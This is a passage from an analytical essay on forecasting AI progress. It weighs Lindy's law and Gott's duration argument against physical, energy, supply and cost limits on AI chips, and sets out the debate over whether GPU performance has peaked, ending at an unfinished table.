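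The rule's wording matters for the same reason. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, but this is true of the mean only if the exponent is 2. With an exponent of 1, the mean remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long lives dominate it. A forecaster has to choose between the two exponents, and using 2 instead of 1 nearly doubles the estimated chance that the AI trend ends within two years.

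Ord shows that the law fails entirely if the risk of ending grows exponentially with age, as the risk of death does for people in later life. This may apply to technologies, since a trend that grows exponentially can use up money or materials at an exponentially growing rate. The law also fades with time if the yearly risk is certain to be above some minimum, however small.

### Choosing when the trend began

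The formula needs a starting date, and several are defensible for AI. Alexander mentions GPT-1 as a possible start and describes 2019 as a somewhat arbitrary convention. (He dates GPT-1 to 2017, but OpenAI released it in 2018.) The table gives the chance of ending within two years for five dates:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Exponent 1/2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
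| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-1, 2018 | 8 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Breakthrough of deep learning in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| AI as a field of research, 1956 | 70 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Moving the trend's start date by one year hardly matters, but moving it from 1956 to 2024 raises the chance from 3% to 50% with the same exponent. Each start date fits a different description of the trend. The latest systems are all of reasoning models, language models, deep learning and AI, much as John Smith was both English and a tuberculosis patient. A forecaster who uses the rule to avoid choosing a reference class still has to choose one to say how old the trend is.

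Astral Codex Ten counts a trend's age from "the last change", but this rule doesn't specify how large a change must be to count, so the forecaster has to decide. For example, METR's data suggest that the doubling time of AI task lengths may have shortened in 2024. The trend was two years old in 2026 if that was a change of shape, but seven years old if it was noise.

### Gott's random visitor

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tried to derive the same rule from the timing of the observation alone. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle half of its existence. In that case, its future would be between one third and three times as long as its past. He predicted with 50% confidence that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more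 years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The title refers to the idea, familiar in astronomy, that observers should not expect to find themselves in a special place. In general form, the chance that something's future lasts at least Y times as long as its past is

1/(1 + Y)

which is the Pareto formula with an exponent of 1. The future then has a 95% chance of lasting between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For the human species, about 200,000 years old, Gott derived a total life of 0.2 to 8 million years. For a seven-year-old trend, the range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

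The rule has done well in tests. Ord reports that of the 44 Broadway plays running when the paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% range. Gott's *Space Longevity* gives a success rate of 94.55% for 313 world leaders, with one case still undecided.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the rule is bound to be about right over many random observations. Ord imagines estimating every person's remaining life once a year from birth to death, always using their current age as the estimate. Half the estimates would be too low and half too high, whatever the true pattern of human lifetimes. But most would be badly wrong. For example, a five-year-old would be expected to live five more years, and an 80-year-old 80 more.

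*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* shows the same weakness in a finished technology. Bathing machines, the wooden carts in which swimmers changed on the beach, were in use for about 185 years from 1735. Doubling their age predicted their total life to within 25% only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of that time. The share is the same for anything, because doubling its age is accurate to within 25% only while that age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of its eventual life.

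### What a known age changes

Caves, a physicist, argues that Gott's reasoning holds only for an observer who does not know the phenomenon's age. In the example of trends that last 5 or 50 years, half of the 55 trends in progress are in the first half of their lives, as Gott's argument requires. But a trend that has lasted six years must be one of the long ones, so it has 44 years left, whereas Gott's rule would predict a median of six more years.

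Once the age a is known, the right formula is

P(future ≥ Y × a) = S((1 + Y)a) / S(a)

where S is the survival curve for that kind of phenomenon. The visitor's random arrival no longer appears in the formula. Gott knew in 1969 that the Wall was eight years old, so he should have taken whatever he already believed about the lifetimes of such walls and excluded those shorter than eight years.

Gott also endorsed a Bayesian derivation that starts with equal probability for every order of magnitude of lifetime, or w(T) proportional to 1/T. It then divides by T again, because any particular age is a smaller part of a longer life. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that this omits an offsetting factor, since a phenomenon that lasts ten times as long is also ten times as likely to be in progress when the visitor arrives. To reach Gott's rule, a forecaster therefore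 has to start with a density proportional to 1/T², which puts less weight on long lifetimes.

Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best available when nobody can identify a time scale for the phenomenon, but he uses dogs to show how badly it does otherwise. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win a bet if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time. By Gott's rule, Gott could expect to make $3,000 from the six bets, but he declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

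Technology trends usually have identifiable time scales, such as the two years between generations of chips. By 2003, microprocessor clock speeds had been rising for 32 years, so the rule would have put the chance of the rise ending within two years at only 6%. It ended the next year, as engineers who understood leakage had warned. Likewise, a forecaster who trusted the ten invented trends would use their survival curve instead of the rule. Three-quarters of the trends that lasted 20 years also lasted 40, while the rule would have predicted half.

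### From duration to ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues reject using Gott's argument to infer that a trend's ceiling is probably about twice its current level. Even if a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's life, the level at that moment is not equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the ceiling, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or near the top.

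Suppose a forecaster observes a logistic curve at a random moment between the dates when it passes 0.1% and 99.9% of its ceiling. The chance that the curve is between 25% and 75% of its ceiling is only 16%, compared with 50% if every level were equally likely. It has a 34% chance of being below 10% and the same chance of being above 90%. If growth has clearly not begun to slow, the trend is probably near the bottom of its curve, where a ceiling of twice the current level would be far too low.

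The two versions of the rule also contradict each other for any exponential trend. If AI task lengths double every seven months, one version implies another seven years of growth, which is 12 doublings, or a factor of 4,096. The other implies that the level will probably double only once more, which leaves about seven months of growth.

Sandberg and colleagues say that Gott's reasoning may apply to the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known, but they advise caution. For a trend that began in 2019 and has not yet reached its inflection point, the median date would be 2033. To turn a date into a level, the forecaster also has to assume a growth rate. At one doubling every seven months, a hundredfold rise takes 3.9 years, and a seven-year-old trend has a 64% chance of lasting that long if the exponent is 1. At one doubling every four months, the rise takes 2.2 years and the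 chance is 76%.

### How well has assuming continuation worked?

Many forecasters use a simpler default and assume that a trend will continue unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. Participants on an online forum disagreed in 2026 about how well this has worked. One argued that people who study a trend's causes often find a real limit, but then something they hadn't thought of takes over and the curve keeps rising. On this view, the causes people can name are only part of what drives a trend, so forecasts based on them predict its end too early. Transistor counts, for example, kept rising after single dies had reached their maximum size.

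Others asked which trends this was true of, and how often. Someone who extended Spain's economic growth from 2009 would have been wrong about the next ten years. One participant objected that a succession of S-curves can have flat stretches of any length between them, and pointed to the "AI winters", long periods when funding and interest collapsed. Someone replied that these winters are hard to see on a chart of how well computers play chess. As with Moore's law, whether progress looks flat depends on the measure. Another participant leaned slightly towards expecting an early slowdown, but thought that knowledge of the causes should usually count for much more than any such default.

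*the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on a similar forum, objects to extending a trend without a causal explanation. If we extended a few years of fast growth at the carmaker Tesla far enough, we would conclude that it would take over the world economy. We reject that forecast because we know what would prevent it. The objection is sound for long forecasts, but the same extrapolation might have predicted Tesla's next year quite well.

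The forecast horizon probably explains much of the disagreement. With an exponent of 1, a seven-year-old trend has an 88% chance of lasting another year, a 50% chance of lasting another seven and a 26% chance of lasting another twenty. In the hindcasts of technology costs, simple extrapolation often worked for about a decade, which also supports continuation only over limited periods.

Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop before some dangerous level should either present a model of the process or accept Lindy's law as the default. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to continue. Under Lindy's law, the trend has only an even chance of lasting another seven years, so they need a model to justify more confidence than that.

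The forum exchange relied on examples, and the ones people think of are mostly famous trends. A better test would take every series in a 1980 statistical yearbook that had grown steadily for ten years, follow each to the present, and treat those still growing as censored. The resulting survival curve would show how often ten-year-old trends last another ten or twenty years, and a forecaster could use it in place of an assumed exponent.

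## Physical and supply limits on AI hardware

Forecasters can estimate some ceilings on AI hardware without using past cases. They can calculate the minimum energy a computation requires, or estimate the future supply of electricity, chips and money. The results depend heavily on which quantity they estimate and which technology they assume.

### Four quantities

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. People use it to measure four different things:

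| Quantity | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of a chip | FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) | H100: 1.4 trillion |
| Performance of a chip | FLOP per second (FLOP/s) | H100: 989 trillion |
| Performance per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price | H100 at $30,000: 33 billion |
| Total computing power installed | FLOP/s, or the equivalent number of H100s | World in early 2026: over 15 million H100s |

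A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's performance (operations per second) is its efficiency (operations per joule) multiplied by its power (watts). Performance can therefore rise without any gain in efficiency if the chip draws more power and its cooling can remove the extra heat.

Chip performance also depends on the precision of the numbers. The first three examples are for 16-bit numbers, but AI systems can often use 8 or 4 bits, which chips process faster. Nvidia lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, four times the H100's figure. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with the H100's 700. Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is therefore only 23% higher than the H100's, while its 8-bit efficiency is 2.7 times as high. An advertisement could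 claim a 35-fold improvement by comparing Rubin's 4-bit performance with the H100's 16-bit performance.

### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into the same one. This lowers the cell's entropy by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least

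E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A colder chip would need less, but a refrigerator would use up the saving. At 30 kelvin each erasure costs a tenth as much, and even a perfect refrigerator needs the other nine-tenths to pump the heat back out into a room at 300 kelvin.

To apply the limit to AI chips, a forecaster has to convert erasures into operations. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, does this for 8-bit numbers:

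1. One joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, which makes about 10.
3. The ceiling is therefore 3 × 10²⁰ / 10, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The 10¹³ in the last step fits the 4-bit efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest at the time, better than their 8-bit efficiency, which was about half as high. Correcting for this hardly changes the result, because Rubin reaches 7.6 × 10¹² at 8 bits, which still leaves room at matching precision for improvement by a factor of 3.9 million, or 6.6 orders of magnitude.

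The count of 10 erasures is much less certain. It is close to the minimum for the operation as a whole, but an ordinary circuit loses information at almost every gate, because a gate's two inputs usually can't be reconstructed from its one output. An 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of gates.

Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that lose no information. In reversible computing, every gate's output contains enough information to recover its input, and the machine clears its workspace by running the steps backwards instead of erasing it. The circuit must also recover the electrical energy stored on its wires, which ordinary chips turn into heat at every switch. Engineers can do this by raising and lowering the voltage slowly, a technique called adiabatic switching.

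Forethought says that reversible computing could conceivably exceed 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J but doesn't estimate by how much. In the simplest adiabatic circuit, the energy lost in each cycle is inversely proportional to the time the cycle takes. Halving the loss therefore halves the speed, so a user needs twice as many chips for the same output. Even if reversible computing works, the cost of the extra chips might stop progress well before any physical limit does.

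### The ceiling for present chip technology

Landauer's limit covers every irreversible computer, including ones that nobody knows how to build. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a lower ceiling for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's digital chips. They aimed for an answer accurate to an order of magnitude. Their formula for the energy of one 4-bit operation has two terms:

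E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V²

The first is the energy for switching transistors, and the second is the energy for charging the wires between them. For each parameter, they estimated the range that a fully optimised chip might reach:

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, with or without control circuits |
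| Wire capacitance per metre, C_L | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

Ho and colleagues did not include a third term for leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, because newer transistors have a different shape and leak far less than older ones. Using one published figure for newer transistors, they calculate that leakage across the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt in total. The lowest figure they cite would make that hundreds of times smaller. If each transistor leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as some older designs did, the chip would waste 520 watts.

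With every parameter at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the two terms are almost equal and the efficiency is about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times, which gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Their mean is lower because an operation uses a lot of energy whenever either term is large. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J.

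The published range for the wiring term alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying by the voltage once instead of squaring it gives these values, and squaring it makes the upper end ten times as high. The central estimate is probably unaffected, since the formula without the square could not have produced a mean above about 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

The voltage is also the most doubtful source of improvement. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the wiring energy by a factor of 49, but chip makers have only lowered it from 1.2 to about 0.7 volts since 2005. Some of the research that Ho and colleagues cite finds that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that the added leakage energy outweighs the savings. Other work puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

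Under the same parameters, ordinary circuits would fall short of Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. If a 4-bit operation needs at least 30 switches and the number grows with the square of the precision, an 8-bit operation needs 120. At one erasure per switch, Landauer's limit would allow 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, a twelfth of Forethought's figure. Ho and colleagues add that storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum. Together, these two factors put the ceiling for ordinary gates two to three orders of magnitude below Forethought's.

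### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues compared their ceiling with the H100 at 16 bits. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because simple multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Going from 4 to 16 bits then costs 16 times as much energy, so the ceiling drops to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The same calculation for Rubin uses Nvidia's specifications and a power of 2,300 watts:

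| Precision | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | H100 (FLOP/J) | Room above H100 | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207-fold | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| 8 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹² | 410-fold | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold |
| 4 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | No 4-bit mode | | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |

The factor-of-five uncertainty applies to all of these, so the room at 8 bits could easily be 30-fold or 770-fold. Rubin has a lower-power setting of 1,800 watts, which would reduce the room by up to a fifth. The table leaves out Nvidia's best-known figure for Rubin, 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, because the chip reaches it only when many of the numbers it multiplies are zero. Otherwise it reaches 35,000 trillion.

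Most of the progress since the H100 has been at low precision. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. The lowest precision still has the most room for improvement, because Rubin gains only a factor of two by going from 8 to 4 bits, while the quadratic rule would allow a factor of four.

A forecaster who mixed the rows by comparing the 4-bit ceiling with the H100's 16-bit efficiency would estimate that a 3,300-fold improvement was still possible, which is 16 times too high. Part of that improvement has already come from the move to shorter numbers and can't be repeated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says there is little or no room to go below 4 bits.

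The overview gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of leading chips, or 29% a year. (It also gives the growth as 40% a year, but that would mean doubling in two years.) The 8-bit gain from the H100 to Rubin averages 28% a year. A 150-fold improvement is a little over seven doublings, so efficiency would reach the central ceiling around 2046 if growth never slowed. Because growth is exponential, making the ceiling five times higher or lower moves the date by only about six years, so even a rough ceiling limits how long the growth can continue.

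The ceiling applies to only one kind of design. Besides reversible circuits, Ho and colleagues exclude analog computing, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. Hoeneisen and Mead's 1972 limit was restricted in the same way, and later designs passed it. Ho and colleagues also mention an estimate that 2005 technology could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Rubin does about 14 billion, although Nvidia designed it mainly for numbers with far fewer bits. The estimate may still be right for 2005 technology, but it would have been too low as a ceiling for chips in general.

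### An earlier forecast of chip performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated a ceiling for the second quantity, operations per second on one chip. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and modeled their performance as a function of transistor size and number of cores. In the model, transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nm, and designers eventually cannot build a useful core from fewer transistors. The median dates for these limits were 2030 and 2033. The model forecast that performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

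That forecast is for 32-bit (single-precision) numbers and excludes tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers and perform most AI computation. On the same measure, Nvidia lists Rubin at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it has just entered the forecast range, a year before the earliest date for the plateau. It is too early to tell whether the forecast is right, and the top of its range is almost eight times Rubin's level.

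However, it has become less relevant to AI. Rubin's 4-bit performance with tensor cores is about 270 times its single-precision performance. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is taken as the ceiling for AI chips, the H100 reached it at 16 bits in 2022.

The second variable, transistors per core, has also moved in an unexpected direction. Epoch assumed that designers would use fewer per core as transistors stopped shrinking, and the machine-learning GPU with the fewest in its data had about 2.4 million. Rubin has about 12 million per core, given its 336 billion transistors and the roughly 27,000 cores that its clock speed and single-precision performance imply. Nvidia has evidently used most of these transistors for tensor cores, memory and connections. Single-precision performance could level off early because customers no longer want more of it, not because of the limit that Epoch modelled.

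Epoch AI listed its main assumptions, including that chips would not gain from stacking circuits in layers. It also used the size in a manufacturing generation's name as a stand-in for transistor size. The two used to shrink together, but the names now understate gate length, so chips are further from the physical limit than they are in the model.

### The cost of electricity

Energy efficiency also limits how much computation a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price. For $33,000, covering the chip and its electricity, the owner gets about 1.6 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, or 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar.

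If chips were free, the buyer would pay only for electricity and get 11 times as much computation per dollar as with the H100. Raising the chips' efficiency to the central efficiency ceiling would multiply that by another 207. Computation per dollar could therefore improve about 2,200-fold from the H100's level before the price of electricity prevented further gains. Cheaper electricity would raise this limit, while the cost of buildings and cooling would lower it.

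### The supply of total computing power

Total computing power has no comparable physical limit in the near future. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their ceiling, running on all the energy the world used in 2021, could do about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations a year, several billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Forethought estimates that AI's energy use could grow by about five orders of magnitude with solar power on Earth, and by another nine if people captured all the sun's energy. For the next decade, a forecaster needs to know how quickly people can build power stations and factories and how much they will pay for them.

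Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total computing power of AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit performance. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

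Growth of 2.5-fold a year strains the supply of every input, including power. Efficiency improves by about 29% a year, so the power that new chips need almost doubles every year. By late 2025, AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of total capacity, according to Epoch's overview. If the total was 20 gigawatts and grew 1.9-fold a year, it would pass 477 gigawatts, the average US electricity output in 2023, before the end of 2030. That much power would be hard to supply even with a very large building programme, so growth will probably slow within a few years unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

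Chip manufacture depends on a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The overview describes this memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. These limits are temporary in principle, because the companies can build more factories, but output grows only as fast as the slowest company expands.

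Money may run short before any material does. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, so 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power requires spending to rise by about two-thirds a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and growth would depend on what lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

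### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI combined such limits into a forecast of the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and the largest had been growing about fourfold a year. For each limit on hardware, the study estimated the supply that one developer could get:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
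|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

The study also considered the supply of training data and signal delays between chips, and both allowed runs at least as large. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. Electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips. The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

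Four years before the deadline, most of the forecast looks sound or somewhat cautious. Its electricity estimate assumed that hardware would become four times as efficient by 2030 and that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations would double that gain. Rubin already provides nearly all of this eightfold improvement. A rack of 72 Rubin chips draws up to 227 kilowatts, by Nvidia's figures, and if cooling adds 20%, it performs about 4.6 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. The study's figures for the H100, including all its supporting equipment, give 5.8 × 10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule. These are peak ratings, and both chips achieve less in actual training.

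The electricity supply has also grown faster than expected. The study's central projection was for AI data centres in the United States to grow by about 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the United States would have about 14 gigawatts even if the world total was only 20.

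The largest data centres are growing at close to the pace the forecast needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time of the record since August 2024 at seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, as the study assumed, the largest feasible run grows 3.9-fold a year. The record in August 2024 was 80,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs roughly 10 million of them for 300 days at 40% of their peak performance. At the recent pace, a single site would have that many in the second half of 2028.

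The study's predicted order of the limits has been less accurate so far. It named high-bandwidth memory as a constraint on chip production but predicted that electricity would run short before chips. In late 2025, however, memory may have been scarcer than electricity. The study also described electricity as a problem that money could solve within three to five years, by building gas or solar plants for about 40% of the cost of the chips. If so, how much companies will invest is the decisive question, which the study set aside.

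### Why progress can stop far below a physical limit

Physics sets an upper bound on a technology's performance, but the actual ceiling is the lowest of all the limits that apply. The speed record the SR-71 set in 1976 was about 300,000 times slower than light, a gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude. Jet aircraft have not gone any faster in the fifty years since, because of engine temperature and cost. The gap of 6.6 orders of magnitude between Rubin and Landauer's limit is no better evidence that chips will continue to improve. Forethought makes the same point in its note, which leaves out human constraints because physical limits are easier to analyse.

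Physics doesn't provide a lower bound on the room for improvement, which would be more useful to a forecaster. It can show that better chips are possible, but not that anyone will find a way to make them at a price customers will pay. Ho and colleagues' estimate is closer to a forecast because it accounts for real wires and transistors. But it is for a chip optimised completely for energy, and a manufacturer may stop earlier if the next improvement costs more than the electricity it saves.

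The bound can still cut off the top of a probability distribution. The sample of five invented finished cases gave a distribution with no upper limit and a 90% range of 0.7 to 170 times the starting level. If a forecaster had that distribution for 8-bit efficiency, Landauer's limit, at 3.9 million times Rubin's level, would remove almost none of it. The central CMOS estimate, at 150 times Rubin's level, would remove slightly more than the top 5%, but only if the forecaster was sure that chips would still use CMOS.

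## Which comparison cases fit AI hardware

Physical limits allow present chip technology perhaps a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but progress could stop long before reaching them. To judge how soon, people have compared AI hardware with things whose growth has already slowed or stopped: transistors, earlier kinds of computer, railways and telephone networks, and animal populations with a limited food supply. In the most detailed recent dispute, the researchers Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu disagree about how much more performance AI hardware can deliver.

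### The case that GPUs have peaked

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that GPUs will no longer improve in any way that matters. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and specialises in running AI models with short numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything people can, so his title covers more than chips. His argument about hardware has four steps:

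1. A processor has to bring data to its circuits before it can calculate. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but help much less with moving data, so memory takes up more and more of the chip.
2. GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, gains have come from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for copying data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
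3. Nothing comparable is left to add. Further changes to number formats would save memory at the cost of speed, or the reverse.
4. Each further improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. Better GPUs used to absorb the cost, and without them there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dettmers expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Like Moore in 1975, he asks which sources of growth designers have used up.

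John Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford, reports in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. A chip can spread that energy over many operations by reusing each number after fetching it. Multiplying two large matrices uses every number in hundreds or thousands of operations, which Hennessy counts as one reason why specialised chips won. The energy needed to move data therefore makes progress harder but doesn't fix a level at which progress must stop.

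The dates in the second step don't fit Nvidia's data-centre chips. The P100 of 2016 already had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, and the V100 of 2017 had tensor cores. So half of the features Dettmers places after the peak came before it. He may have had in mind consumer graphics cards, which got tensor cores in 2018.

Dettmers has unusual authority on the third step. In a later post, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he writes that Nvidia built his research findings on short numbers into its Blackwell chips, and that such research had reached diminishing returns. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also calls it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter.

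Dettmers has predicted an early end before. In about 2020, posting on LessWrong as tim_dettmers, he listed physical limits, including the size of atoms, heat removal and the speed of light, and expected chips to reach them all "within a couple of years". He thought another two orders of magnitude were realistic, plus one or two from models that run better on many chips at once.

The date was wrong, because Nvidia's leading chip of 2026 does 13 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its 2020 counterpart. He also expected models to improve little, but METR's time horizon for the best systems has since risen from minutes to hours. The 13-fold gain is still well within his two orders of magnitude.

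### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI has the best data on whether performance per dollar has peaked. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gains nothing on this measure. Across all AI chips sold in a quarter, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, although the two end points alone give 40%.

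Growth ran at 6% a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100% as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. Because the twelve quarters contain only one such change, the 90% interval probably understates how much growth could differ over the next few years.

Performance per dollar did not peak in 2018 on this measure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also a gain of 49% a year. Dettmers could object that much of this gain comes from tensor cores and 4-bit numbers, and the data support him. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, the GB300 gives only about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar as the P100, a gain of 5% a year. That figure understates progress in AI chips, because Nvidia's customers no longer want much more of that kind of arithmetic.

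The more recent gain is easier to take apart. Epoch's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the GB300, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Combined with Nvidia's specifications, they give the following breakdown:

| Change from the H100 to the GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two dies instead of one | × 2.0 |
| More transistors on each die | × 1.3 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor | × 0.97 |
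| Extra speed at 4 bits, after allowing for the shorter numbers | × 1.5 |
| Higher price | ÷ 1.63 |
| **Bit-operations per dollar** | **× 2.33** |

A second die doesn't improve performance per dollar if the price doubles too. It helped here because Nvidia charged about $21,000 per die instead of $26,000. The extra speed at 4 bits is the kind of gain that Dettmers considers exhausted. The GB300 is no faster than its predecessor, the GB200, on 16-bit numbers and costs more, which makes it 12% worse value for 16-bit work.

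The two sides can therefore look at the same two chips and see rapid progress or none:

| What the buyer counts | GB300 per dollar, relative to the H100 |
|---|---|
| Operations, 4-bit on the new chip against 16-bit on the old | 9.3 |
| Bit-operations | 2.3 |
| 16-bit operations | 1.6 |
| 32-bit operations without tensor cores | 0.7 |

The first row mixes precisions, as does Huang's law, the claim that GPU performance more than doubles every two years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that this mixing makes the law show nearly double the progress that a consistent measure shows. Epoch AI finds that chip performance at a fixed 16 bits has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

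Bit-operations are probably the fairest measure for AI, because developers do use shorter numbers and the measure gives no credit for the shortening itself. But someone forecasting the next decade needs to know which gains can recur, and for that the 16-bit figures are more useful. The next table sets them against transistor counts:

| GPU | Year | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Operations per billion transistors (trillions) |
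|---|---|---|---|---|
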